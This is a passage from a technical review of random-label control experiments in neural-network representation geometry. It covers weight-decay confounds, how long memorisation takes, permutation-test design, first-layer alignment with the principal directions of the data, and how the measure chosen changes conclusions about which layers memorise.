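Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, so its total effect depends on the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and 391 updates per epoch, weight decay alone would leave the weights at about 79% of their original size after 12 epochs of ordinary gradient descent and 49% after 36. In real training, the gradients counteract the shrinkage, but the longer run still applies weight decay three times as often.

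Weight decay matters for dimension because in practice it doesn't shrink all directions equally. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, stronger decay lowered the effective rank of the weights in four architectures, and very strong decay made the weights collapse altogether. If a control reaches a low dimension after a long run with weight decay, the decay may have caused part of the reduction that a researcher would otherwise attribute to memorisation. Maennel and colleagues used no weight decay, dropout or other regularisation. If the real run needs decay, an extra pair of runs without it would show whether the comparison depends on decay.

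Some controls do not fully fit their labels by the end of training. The recurrent network in the same thesis did not fit its random labels perfectly, and several of Attri and Guth's networks failed to memorise random pixels within 100 epochs. Attri and Guth recorded these networks as not having memorised the data in that time. Recording them as taking 100 epochs would have understated how hard the task was. Dropping them without comment would be worse in a geometric comparison, because only the networks that memorised more easily would remain.

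If the control hasn't yet fitted its labels, a difference between it and the real run may not reflect memorisation. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Sun and colleagues, the network's predictions at epoch 50 matched the assigned noisy labels for only 7–11% of the corrupted examples, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Yet those examples already had higher persistence than the clean ones, so the noisy labels had changed the geometry before the network had visibly memorised them. The simplest remedy is to train for longer. A wider network or a smaller dataset may also help, as long as the real run changes in the same way.

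### Twenty networks that memorised the same labels

A single control run gives one value for each geometric measure, and that value might have been different with other initial weights. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on one set of random labels, which provide the most direct evidence of how large such differences can be. They also trained 20 networks on true labels and 20 on random pixels in place of the images. All were small convolutional networks, and those within a group differed only in their initial weights. Training stopped after 100 epochs, or earlier if the networks had fitted the training set almost perfectly and their predictions on it agreed.

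They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For M networks that assign class probabilities p₁, …, p_M to an image, with average p̄, it is

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of the networks are certain that an image shows a cat and half that it shows a dog. Each has zero entropy, but their average is split evenly between two classes, so the divergence is 1 bit. If every network were itself undecided between cat and dog, the two terms would be equal and the divergence would be zero. The measure therefore picks up conflict between networks and ignores doubt that they share.

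With true labels, disagreement stayed low on training and test images. With random labels, the networks disagreed for a time even on the training images before coming to agree on them. Attri and Guth compared the disagreement on test images with the level expected from 20 equally confident networks if each network's top class were random. Networks trained on random pixels matched that level closely, while those trained on random labels stayed somewhat below it. The gap might mean that networks trained on photographs share some tendencies in their predictions, or only that they were not all equally confident. In further experiments, the label predicted for a test image was evenly distributed over the classes as the initial weights varied, so any shared tendency is probably small.

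The second part of the study measured how long memorisation takes. It covered three kinds of data, five training-set sizes from 3,125 to 50,000 images, eight network widths and two training policies, for 240 runs. One policy kept the batch size at 108 and the learning rate at 0.01, so larger datasets meant more updates per epoch. The other raised both in proportion to dataset size, which kept the number of updates per epoch at about 29.

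An epoch presents each image once, so the number of epochs is also the number of presentations per example. Under the fixed policy, the number needed to reach 95% training accuracy with n images closely followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n.

The constant b was nearly the same for all three kinds of data, between 72,000 and 78,000, while a differed. Taking b as 75,000 gives these approximate values:

| Training data | a | Presentations needed with 3,125 images | Presentations needed with 50,000 images |
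|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

Training took about 1.7 times as long with random labels as with true ones on the smallest set, and about three times as long on the full set. A researcher who estimated the extra training time from a small subset would therefore stop the full control too early.

Attri and Guth take the falling numbers as evidence against independent storage, but the formula also has a less surprising reading. Multiplying it by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b. The second term would then be a start-up phase of about 75,000 presentations, or roughly 700 updates, which the network goes through once whatever the task or the size of the dataset. After that phase, each example would need the same number of presentations, and the average would fall only because the start-up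 presentations were divided among more examples. We can't tell from the curve which reading is right. It rests on one run for each dataset size, and Attri and Guth offer it as a compact description, not a scaling law.

Networks trained on true or random labels needed fewer presentations on larger datasets under both policies. For random pixels, this advantage disappeared when the batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset, and the networks trained on a quarter, half or all of the data never memorised it completely.

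The network width needed to fit random labels under the fixed policy also grew, roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so sixteen times as many images needed a network about three times as wide. With random pixels, the exponent was 0.5 to 0.7. An architecture that easily fits the true labels may therefore be too narrow to fit the control data.

In geometric work, a single control is a poor guide to what memorising networks do with new images. Even on the training images, the 20 networks differed more in the middle of training than at the end, so comparing controls only at the last checkpoint may understate how much they differ earlier.

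It is uncertain how far this carries over to geometry, because the experiment compared predictions, not activation clouds. Networks that give different labels to the same image could still have clouds of the same dimension, and networks that agree on every training label could still arrange the images differently internally. A researcher therefore has to train several controls and measure how much the geometric quantity varies across them.

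Training the control takes little time at this scale. The 20 random-label networks took about 91 minutes in total on one A100 graphics processor, or about four and a half minutes each.

### Ten shuffles against one reference

In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) repeated their controls in a geometric comparison. They trained LSTMs to classify the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its brain activity. Each recording had 600 time steps and belonged to one of eight classes.

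Their method draws a three-dimensional map of a network's units over the course of training. Each point is one unit at one time step and one epoch, and points with similar activity across the recordings lie close together. The method first standardises each unit's activity to remove differences in scale. The map differs from the activation clouds discussed so far, whose points are inputs. Xie and colleagues computed two kinds of entropy from this map. Intra-step entropy measures how widely the units spread out at one time step, and inter-step entropy measures how widely a single unit moves over the sequence.

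The random-label analysis used LSTMs with 100 units. The labels of a chosen number of classes were randomly reassigned, while the others were left intact. Each level of shuffling had ten different random reassignments. The hyperparameters were kept the same, and the final epoch was analysed. Most runs reached a training loss near zero within 200 epochs.

As Xie and colleagues shuffled more classes, the mean, maximum, variance and last-time-step value of intra-step entropy fell. They also compared the whole distribution of these entropies with that of a reference network trained on correct labels, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions). Both measures grew with the amount of shuffling.

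The repeated shuffles guard against a result that depends on one unusual set of labels, and the graded levels show a consistent trend. The main weakness is that there is only one reference network. Networks trained on correct labels from different starting weights would also be some distance apart, and measuring that distance would have required several true-label runs. A distance of 0.2 between a control and the reference would be striking if correctly trained networks were typically 0.02 apart, but unremarkable if they were typically 0.2 apart.

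The controls also make the entropies harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues saw intra-step entropy rise and inter-step entropy fall as LSTMs of 10 to 50 units, trained on true labels, began to overfit. They suggested that the rise reflected growing memorisation of the inputs. But in the random-label networks, where memorisation was unavoidable, intra-step entropy was lower than with true labels and many of the inter-step curves were higher, which is the opposite of the changes seen during overfitting.

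The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one comparison follows a network over time and the other compares different networks at the same epoch. The networks also differed in size. But the controls don't support reading a rise in intra-step entropy as a general marker of memorisation. Xie and colleagues claim only from this experiment that their measures respond when the link between inputs and labels breaks down, and the results show that.

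### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher predicts in advance that, at the first checkpoint above 99% training accuracy, a layer's participation ratio will be lower in the real run than in the controls. In this invented example, the ratio is 15, 18, 19, 21 and 22 in the five controls and 13 in the real run.

The real run is lower than all five controls, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If randomising the labels made no difference to the measure, each of the six runs would be equally likely to have the lowest value. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the smallest this design can produce. The test uses only ranks, so the p-value would be the same whether the real run scored 13 or 3. To reach the conventional 0.05 threshold with a single real run, the researcher needs 19 controls, which would make the smallest possible p-value 1/20.

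Repeating the real run is far more efficient. With five real runs and five controls, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten values belong to the real runs. If labels made no difference, all 252 would be equally likely, and the real runs would have the five lowest values in only one of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/252, or about 0.004. If the real runs score 11, 12, 13, 14 and 16 against the same five controls, the real run at 16 lies above the control at 15. Only one other arrangement gives the real runs a lower sum of ranks, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

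The next table compares four designs. The last column is based on 12 epochs for a real run and 36 for a control, which is roughly how long each takes to reach 95% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 set under Attri and Guth's fixed policy.

| Real runs | Controls | Smallest one-sided p-value | Total epochs of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 192 |
| 1 | 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 696 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 144 |
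| 5 | 5 | 1/252 ≈ 0.004 | 240 |

Three real runs and three control runs can reach the same significance level as one real run and 19 controls, with about a fifth of the training. Xie and colleagues compared ten shuffles at each level with one reference, so a test of this kind could not have given them a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Two more true-label runs would have lowered that minimum to 1/286. Sometimes a single real run is unavoidable, for example when a published model is too expensive to retrain. The result then applies only to that model, not to its training procedure in general.

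These figures assume that all the runs are independent. If each real run shares its initial weights with one control, the runs form pairs, and the appropriate test swaps "real" and "control" only within a pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the minimum p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, compared with 1/252 for five independent runs of each kind. Reaching 1/256 takes eight pairs. Pairing can still be the better choice, because it removes variation from the starting weights and so makes small differences easier to see. Each control should have its own set of random labels.

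With few runs, even a large difference between the real run and the control can fail to reach statistical significance, so a high p-value doesn't show that the two have the same geometry. Researchers often use controls to argue that a sign is uninformative, but that argument holds only if the sign is about as strong in the control. They should report the size of the difference with a confidence interval and, ideally, say beforehand how small a difference they would treat as negligible.

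Raw values also leave out where the networks started. Suppose the real run ends at 14 and the control at 40. If both started at 40, only the real run changed. If both started at 27, they moved equally far in opposite directions, and half of the gap comes from the effect of random labels on the control. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) shows that controls can move a long way. A classifier built on the features of a network trained on random labels consistently did worse on test data than one built on random, untrained features. It is therefore worth measuring every network at step 0 and reporting the change since then alongside the final value. If a real run and its control share their initial weights, the gap between their changes equals the gap between their final values, but the changes also show how far each network moved.

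Geometric studies usually measure more than one layer or checkpoint. Ten layers at 20 checkpoints make 200 comparisons, and about ten of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if labels had no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025. With five real runs and five controls, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004, so even a clear difference can't meet the corrected threshold. With eight of each, the smallest is 1/12,870, or about 0.00008, so a clear difference could meet it.

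The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring layers and successive checkpoints tend to give similar results. A permutation test on the largest difference takes this into account. The researcher computes a standardised difference between real runs and controls for each of the 200 combinations and records the largest. The researcher then reassigns the labels "real" and "control" among the ten networks in each of the 252 possible ways, recalculating all 200 differences and recording the largest each time. If the original maximum is higher than all the others, the p-value is 1/252, which already accounts for the search through layers and checkpoints. Each network's measurements have to stay together when its label changes, to preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers.

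Choosing one layer and one checkpoint before looking at the results takes less computation. Pilot runs can guide that choice, as long as the final test leaves them out.

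## What early layers learn from random labels

A network can learn about its images even while it memorises random labels. For example, Maennel and colleagues found that first-layer weights align with the inputs whether the labels are true or random. They proved this for random labels in an idealised case, and their experiments suggest that the alignment can speed up later training.

### Why the weights line up with the inputs

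A filter in a convolutional layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a small patch of the image. A 3 × 3 pixel patch with three colour channels contains 27 numbers, so each patch and each filter is a point in the same 27-dimensional space. Each set of points has its own covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors are the principal directions of the set.

Proposition 1 in the paper assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, that the initial weights have no preferred direction, and that the labels are independent of the inputs. For a convolutional layer, it also assumes that the patches are independent of one another and do not overlap. Under these conditions, the trained first-layer weights average zero, and their covariance matrix has the same principal directions as the covariance matrix of the inputs.

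The proof rests on symmetry, and two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Take inputs with two independent coordinates, x₁ with variance 9 and x₂ with variance 1. A first-layer unit with weights w₁ and w₂ computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ before its activation function. Now compare a training run with its mirror image:

1. Flip the sign of x₁ in every training input. A Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric, so the flipped dataset is as likely as the original. The random labels don't depend on the inputs, so they are just as likely to accompany the flipped ones.
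2. Flip the sign of w₁ in every first-layer unit at the start of training. The initial weights have no preferred direction, so this starting point is equally likely too.
3. The two flips cancel, because (−w₁)(−x₁) = w₁x₁. Every unit produces the same output as before, so the loss and the updates to all later layers stay the same.
4. The gradient for w₁ is an error signal multiplied by x₁, so it changes sign. The gradient for w₂ doesn't. After the update, the two runs are still mirror images, and they remain so until training ends.

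For every run in which a unit ends at (w₁, w₂), there is an equally likely run in which it ends at (−w₁, w₂). The products w₁w₂ and −w₁w₂ cancel when averaged over runs, so the two weights are uncorrelated. The principal directions of the weights are therefore the coordinate axes, which are also the principal directions of the data. If both coordinates had variance 9, any rotation would leave the data distribution unchanged, so by the same argument the weights would vary equally in all directions.

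The first step can fail with true labels. Suppose the label records whether x₁ + x₂ is positive. If we flip the sign of x₁ and keep the labels, they no longer follow this rule, so the flipped dataset could not have occurred. The units might then favour the diagonal, which is not a principal direction of the data.

The result holds for any number of random classes, any learning rate and any architecture above the first layer. It also holds with weight decay, which treats all directions alike. Maennel and colleagues include Adam among the methods that the proof covers, but this seems too broad, because standard Adam rescales the update to each weight separately. This rescaling preserves symmetry under flips along the coordinate axes, as in the example above, but generally not under flips along the principal directions of image patches, which combine many pixels.

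The proposition also describes an average over many runs, or a single run of an infinitely wide network, so one network with 64 filters gives only a rough estimate of the weight covariance.

### Measuring the alignment

Real images aren't Gaussian and patches usually overlap, so the alignment in a real network can only be approximate. Maennel and colleagues measure the departure with a misalignment score. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the weights and v₁, v₂, … for the principal directions of the data, each of length 1. If the data have a different variance along each direction, the score is

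M = Σᵢ (√(aᵢbᵢ) − 1), with aᵢ = vᵢᵀΣvᵢ and bᵢ = vᵢᵀΣ⁻¹vᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the variance of the weights along the data direction vᵢ, and bᵢ is the corresponding entry for the inverse matrix. If vᵢ is also a principal direction of the weights, bᵢ equals 1/aᵢ and the term is zero. Otherwise the term is positive.

If the data directions are the coordinate axes and the weights have variances 4 and 1 along them, then a₁ = 4, b₁ = 1/4, and a₂ and b₂ are both 1, so the score is 0. If the weight covariance is then rotated by 45 degrees, the variance along each axis becomes (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and the corresponding entry of the inverse becomes (1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.625. Their product is 1.5625, whose square root is 1.25, so each axis contributes 0.25 and the score is 0.5.

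The score is designed to penalise rotation lightly when the weights vary by similar amounts in different directions. With variances of 1.1 and 1, the same rotation gives a score of only about 0.002. The directions would then be nearly impossible to estimate from a finite sample of filters, so a large penalty would mostly reflect noise.

Because of this leniency, a low score alone doesn't show that training aligned the weights with the data. Weights that vary equally in all directions score 0 against any set of axes, and an untrained layer comes close to this. Maennel and colleagues therefore also scored the trained filters against a random set of perpendicular directions. They trained a small network with 256 convolutional filters on CIFAR-10, using either true or random labels. Throughout training, the score against the data directions stayed very small compared with the score against the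 random directions, which shows that the weights had developed preferred directions and that these matched the directions of the data.

Another experiment pooled the first-layer filters of 70 wide residual networks, a common type of image classifier, after training them on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The filters covered 5 × 5 pixels to make them easier to view. The directions in which the filters varied most looked much like the matching data directions, or weighted sums of two data directions. This match was not obvious in individual filters, so a researcher who only inspects those could easily miss it.

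Minor weight directions take more filters to estimate than leading ones. Maennel and colleagues compared two groups of 30 such networks, each group with 1,920 filters in total. The leading weight directions of the two groups had an inner product of 0.974, where 1 means identical, but the eleventh directions had an inner product of only 0.598. The data directions were much easier to estimate, since two sets of 30,000 images gave inner products above 0.975 for every direction. If a minor weight direction differs between two runs, the cause may be too few filters.

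### How data variance becomes weight variance

Once the principal directions are known, we only need to describe how much the weights vary along each one. Maennel and colleagues do this with a transfer function, which maps the standard deviation σᵢ of the data along a direction to the standard deviation τᵢ of the weights along the same direction.

In their experiments, the curve typically rose and then fell, so the weights varied most along directions of intermediate data variance. On CIFAR-10 it had roughly this shape for both true and random labels. On synthetic Gaussian data it was smooth, and in some settings only the rising or only the falling part appeared. It was more irregular on natural images. This irregularity almost disappeared when the researchers stitched images together from unrelated patches, so most of it came from correlations between neighbouring patches.

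They offer an informal explanation. Directions with more data variance produce larger gradients, so the weights grow faster along them, which accounts for the rise. But a direction with very high variance would dominate a unit's output. In the two-dimensional example, equal weight variances would already give x₁ 90% of the output variance, and four times as much weight variance along x₁ would raise that to 97%. Training may limit the weights along such a direction so that the others still affect the output. The example is fairly close to real images, since among 5 × 5 patches from CIFAR-10, the leading direction had a variance of 12.3 and the next 1.45.

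Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, derived a formula for a similar curve, which they call the energy profile. Their model is a two-layer linear convolutional network that starts from very small weights and minimises squared error. If the labels are uncorrelated with the inputs, the size of the weights along a direction with data variance λ² after t steps at learning rate η is proportional to

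(1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ.

Labels still drive learning in this model, but only through chance correlations with the inputs, which occur in any finite dataset. On average, the size of these correlations is proportional to λ, so the formula can be used without any information about the labels. The next table gives its results for the example with variances 9 and 1, using a learning rate of 0.01.

| Training steps | Weight size where data variance is 9 | Weight size where data variance is 1 | Ratio |
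|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.3 |

At first, the weights are larger along the direction with more variance. Learning finishes sooner along that direction, so the weights along the other direction eventually become larger. In the limit, the weights exactly compensate for the differences in variance, which is known as whitening. At any finite step, the curve rises for low-variance directions, where the weights are still growing, and falls for high-variance ones, where they have finished. The formula therefore gives the rise and fall without any competition between directions.

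The formula's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the profiles of real nonlinear networks, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps in the formula to fit each network. This agreement matters for controls because the predicted profile changes with training time. A control that takes three times as long to fit its labels may be further along the same curve, so the longer training alone could explain a difference from the real run, regardless of what the labels mean.

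### Faster training after random labels

Data-aligned weights can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with five random classes. They then replaced its output layer and continued training on 25,000 different images. The network fitted the new images faster than one trained from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random.

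Larger weights can't explain this gain, because Maennel and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to their initial norm before the second round. The gain was only in training speed, and the final test accuracy on true labels was lower.

They then tested whether the weight covariance could explain the speed-up. In a small network with one convolutional layer, they replaced the filters learned from random labels with new ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance, and gave the other layers fresh random weights. Averaged over 12 runs, training was as fast as with the original learned filters, within measurement error. The speed-up therefore didn't depend on any particular learned filter.

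For deeper layers, they built the filters without any training on random labels. The first-layer filters were the 16 leading principal directions of the image patches, scaled by hand-picked factors. They passed the images through this layer, computed the principal directions of its output, and used those to build the next layer. The table below compares these layers with layers pre-trained on random labels, after 100 or 1,000 steps of training on true labels.

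| Convolutional layers replaced | Test accuracy, 100 steps: constructed / pre-trained | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps: constructed / pre-trained | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps: constructed / pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% / 31% | 58% / 58% | 53% / 53% |
| First | 33% / 34% | 61% / 70% | 55% / 51% |
| First two | 37% / 37% | 67% / 75% | 56% / 53% |
| All three | 40% / 39% | 68% / 78% | 56% / 57% |

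After 100 steps, the pre-trained layers and the constructed filters were nearly equal, and most of the improvement came from the second and third layers. Maennel and colleagues describe the results as very similar, which fits the test accuracies when all three layers are replaced. But after 1,000 steps, the pre-trained layers were ten percentage points ahead in training accuracy, and other scale factors raised the constructed filters' 68% to at most 72%. Input statistics therefore explain the early gain well, but training on random labels seems to have added something that helped the network fit its training set without helping it on new images.

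The choice of directions mattered much more than the scale factors. When the filters used the 16 directions with the least variance, test accuracy after 100 steps was 15%, about half that of ordinary random weights.

The speed-up was common but not universal. Maennel and colleagues trained 3,120 models across a range of settings. ResNet18, a residual network, trained faster after training on random labels in every ImageNet experiment. But they had not rescaled its weights, so a change in the effective learning rate might explain the speed-up. The two architectures they did rescale showed no gain in the ImageNet series with the smaller training sets.

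Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, extend the finding to transformers. They trained the GPT-2 architecture from random weights on images with random labels. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe for the true classes by 11.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 on CIFAR-100. In their CIFAR-10 runs, this architecture fitted only 34.2% of its random labels, so features can apparently improve well before a network has memorised its data. Luo and Shen also restate the alignment theorem for inputs from any distribution with a given covariance. The symmetry proof doesn't support that, because a skewed distribution can have the same covariance as a Gaussian but lack its mirror symmetry.

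*Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) repeats small datasets to speed up learning. It also includes a convergence proof for two-stage training that begins on a small set with random labels and continues with real ones.

### When later layers cancel the gain

When Maennel and colleagues used 50 random classes in the first round and slightly larger initial weights, the same VGG16 architecture then trained more slowly than it did from scratch. They identified the later layers as the probable cause.

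The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative. The researchers counted how many held-out images activated each unit. During training on random labels, units in the later layers became specialised, responding to fewer images. When the labels changed for the second round, activity in these layers dropped abruptly and didn't recover. A unit that outputs zero for every training image receives no gradient, so it can't adapt to the new task, and the network is left with fewer working units than a fresh one.

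Widening the last hidden layer of a smaller network from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the problem. This supports the explanation that training slows because units stop working, since a wider layer should have enough working units left.

The result for the whole network therefore combines a benefit in the early layers with possible damage in the later ones. This may be why *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* found that features from a network trained on random labels did worse than those from an untrained network. That comparison also used fixed features, whereas Maennel and colleagues let the transferred layers keep learning. Anyone who wants to know whether a control has useful early features should test those layers separately.

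### Colours and textures in memorising networks

Principal directions are hard to interpret, so it helps to ask whether memorising networks also represent properties that people recognise. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained InceptionV3, a larger Inception network, on photographs of 47 categories of texture. One network learned the true labels and another memorised fully random ones. They then used linear regressions to predict simple image properties from an early layer's activations. Eleven of the properties described colour, such as the share of blue pixels, and six were texture statistics, such as contrast.

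On images that the regressions had not seen, the memorising network had a lower squared prediction error than the network with true labels for the colour cyan (0.032 compared with 0.070) and for a texture statistic called energy (0.017 compared with 0.030). The network with true labels had a lower error for orange (0.21 compared with 0.29) and for a statistic called correlation (0.08 compared with 0.10).

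The quality of the regression fits over the course of training showed the same mixed pattern. Graziani and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two networks for nine of the 17 properties. White was easy to predict from both almost from the start. For the remaining seven, including orange, red, contrast and homogeneity, the fit was markedly worse in the memorising network. The true labels might have mattered only for these seven. An effect on contrast would make sense, since the true labels were texture categories, but several runs of each kind would be needed to show that the difference is reliable.

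Graziani and colleagues conclude that learning colour and texture is useful for memorising, but their results don't show whether the network used these properties to memorise. A linear regression can recover a property from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

The comparison with an untrained network is also less informative than it looks. The regression on the untrained layer had squared errors from 200,000 to 2 million. Colour was measured as a share of the pixels, so even guessing the same share every time would give a squared error below 1. The regression must have become unstable, so its large errors don't show that the untrained layer had no information about colour.

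They also trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits with varying amounts of label noise. The area of a digit was easiest to predict from the first hidden layer, at every level of noise. This is unsurprising, because the area is close to a sum of pixel brightnesses, which a wide first layer can preserve without learning anything about digits. (Label noise had more effect further up, which bears on where memorisation happens.)

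### First layers that look untrained

*How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024), a later study, seems to point the other way. Sharon and Dar trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, long after it had fitted all its training labels, and compared each layer at different epochs using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each checkpoint, CKA uses a table of dot products between the activations of every pair of images. It is the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centring, and equals 1 if the centred tables match up to an overall scale.

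Once the network fitted its training set perfectly, its first layer had a CKA of nearly 1 with the untrained layer. It was more similar to the untrained layer than to its own state around the epochs with the best test accuracy. Its CKA with other random initialisations was 1–3% lower.

The effect appeared in networks of the standard width or slightly below, but not in even narrower ones that also fitted their data perfectly. Weight decay weakened it. With stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the first layer behaved somewhat differently but remained very similar to the untrained layer.

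As a second measure, Sharon and Dar trained linear probes on the first layer at different epochs and checked how often the probes' predictions agreed. By this measure, the layer also moved back towards its untrained state around the point of perfect fitting, but it had moved away again by the end of training.

Sharon and Dar present their CKA results as evidence against a general claim by Chowers and Weiss, who had found that trained first layers differ greatly from untrained ones. Sharon and Dar suggest that their results differ because they trained for much longer. That may be part of the reason, but the two papers' measures could also give different results for the same layer.

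Return to the example with data variances of 9 and 1, and suppose that the first layer is linear. If the weights have the same principal directions as the data, CKA depends only on how much variance each direction contributes to the layer's output, which is the data variance times the weight variance. An untrained layer has equal weight variances, so the contributions are 9 and 1. If training makes the weight variance four times as large along the first direction, they become 36 and 1. The CKA is then

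(9 × 36 + 1 × 1) / (√(9² + 1²) × √(36² + 1²)) ≈ 0.997.

The weights have changed from having no preferred direction to having a strong one, but CKA barely drops because the first direction already dominated the activations. If the weight variance became four times as large along the second direction instead, CKA would still be 0.95. It would take complete whitening to lower it to 0.78.

The measure that Chowers and Weiss use has the opposite weakness. They correlate the energy profiles of trained and untrained networks and find values near zero. But an untrained profile is almost flat, and correlation ignores a profile's average level and the size of its variations. A trained profile that ranged from 1.00 to 1.05 could have the same near-zero correlation with it as one that ranged from 1 to 5. A near-zero correlation therefore shows that the pattern is new, but not how far the weights have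 moved.

So a first layer's weights can align with the data even when its CKA with an untrained layer is close to 1. The studies also used different labels. Sharon and Dar randomised at most 20% of theirs, so their results don't directly describe a fully random control.

The formula for the energy profile suggests how a layer might come to look untrained and then change again. In the earlier table, the ratio between the two weight sizes falls from 3 to 0.3, and at around step 40 it passes through 1, its value in an untrained layer. This link is speculative because the formula describes a linear network trained by plain gradient descent, and a real first layer has many more than two directions. Computing the energy profile and CKA on the same checkpoints would be a simple way to test it.

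The first layer is not very important for accuracy under either account. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of deep VGG networks at its random initial weights, performance hardly changed because later layers could compensate. Likewise, in the layer-by-layer table, the first layer contributed only a small part of the early gain.

### What would show an effect of the labels

Random-label runs can produce early filters that follow the principal directions of the images, and early features that work better than those of an untrained network. Neither result therefore shows that the network learned anything from the labels. A claim about the labels requires the real run to differ from the control, at comparable checkpoints, by more than repeated runs of the same kind differ from one another.

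Chowers and Weiss emphasise how similar the energy profiles are for true and random labels, with correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. But networks trained on true labels from different starting weights agreed even more closely, at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10 at least, the gap looks larger than the variation between runs, so there may be a small difference to explain. It could come from the meaning of the labels or from the longer time that random labels take to fit. Comparing random-label networks with one another would show whether they vary more than true-label networks do.

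Chowers and Weiss also created a case in which the labels clearly mattered. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a new label from 1 to 10 according to how strongly its patches varied along one principal direction, a property that a first-layer filter can detect. For the fifteenth of the 27 directions, the correlation between the profiles with these labels and with random ones dropped to around zero. When they instead amplified one direction in all the images and left the labels unchanged, the profiles for true and random labels changed together.

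Relabelling images by a known feature is a useful test of a geometric measure's sensitivity. If the measure can't distinguish a run trained on those labels from a control, its failure to distinguish the control from the real run means little.

The misalignment score could fail this test. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the label depends on the size of x₁ but not its sign. Flipping x₁ leaves every label correct, so the symmetry proof still applies and the score is zero in theory, even if the network learns to put much more weight on x₁. The effect would appear only in the transfer function. A label that depends on x₁ + x₂ could turn the weights towards the diagonal, and the score might detect that change. Researchers should therefore check both the directions of the weights and the variance along each direction.

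First-layer filters are probably not the most promising place to look for differences between true and random labels, because small patches contain little information about what an image shows. The differences in rank and alignment that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found were in the inner layers. With true labels, the alignment persisted even without weight decay, so weight decay alone can't explain it.

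The relevant measure for features is the gain over the control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear probe on an early layer reaches 40% accuracy in an untrained network, 52% in the control and 70% in the real run. Training on true labels raised probe accuracy by 30 percentage points, but training on random labels already raised it by 12, so only the remaining 18 points are evidence that the network learned something from the true labels.

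If memorising random labels has damaged a layer in the control run, that damage will add to the real run's lead over the control, so the comparison should also include the untrained network's score.

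## Finding the depth at which memorisation appears

Early layers learn similar features from random and true labels, so the effect of the labels probably appears in later layers. Stephenson and colleagues measured memorisation layer by layer and found that it appears abruptly in the last few. Later studies support part of that account. But one measure can show extensive memorisation in a layer where another shows none, so any claim about depth needs to specify the measure used.

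### Four groups of examples from one network

In their main experiment, Stephenson and colleagues permuted half of the labels in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and trained VGG-16 on the result. They then analysed the network on four groups of examples:

- Unpermuted examples kept their true labels in training.
- Permuted examples received random labels in training, and the analysis groups them by those random labels.
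- Restored examples are the same images as the permuted ones, but the analysis groups them by their true labels.
- Test examples are new images, grouped by their true labels.

Suppose the network learned to label a photograph of a tiger as "bus". The photograph belongs to the bus manifold as a permuted example and to the tiger manifold as a restored one. Its activations are the same in both cases, so any difference between the permuted and restored manifolds comes from the grouping alone.

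The drawback is that half of the labels were true, and these shaped the features of every image. The design shows how a network handles noise mixed with real labels, which may differ from how it memorises a fully random set.

### Capacity, radius and dimension

Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate whole classes. A random split of P class manifolds in a space of N features assigns all points of each class to one of two sides, chosen at random. The capacity is the highest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can separate the two sides in most random splits.

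The possible range of capacity follows from Cover's theorem, which implies that a flat boundary can separate about half of all random splits when there are twice as many points as features. If each of the 100 classes shrank to a single point, separating them would take about 50 features, for a capacity of 100/50 = 2. Stephenson and colleagues used 50 examples per class. If the examples in each class had nothing in common, the full set would behave like 5,000 unrelated points, and separating the classes would take about 2,500 features, for a capacity of 100/2,500 = 0.04. A capacity near 0.04 means the layer doesn't group the examples by the labels used in the analysis.

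Radius and dimension help explain why the capacity is high or low. Both come from a class's anchor points, which determine where a separating boundary can go. The manifold radius R measures how far these points spread from the class centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The manifold dimension D measures how many directions they spread in. D depends only on the parts of the manifold that affect the boundary, unlike the participation ratio and intrinsic dimension.

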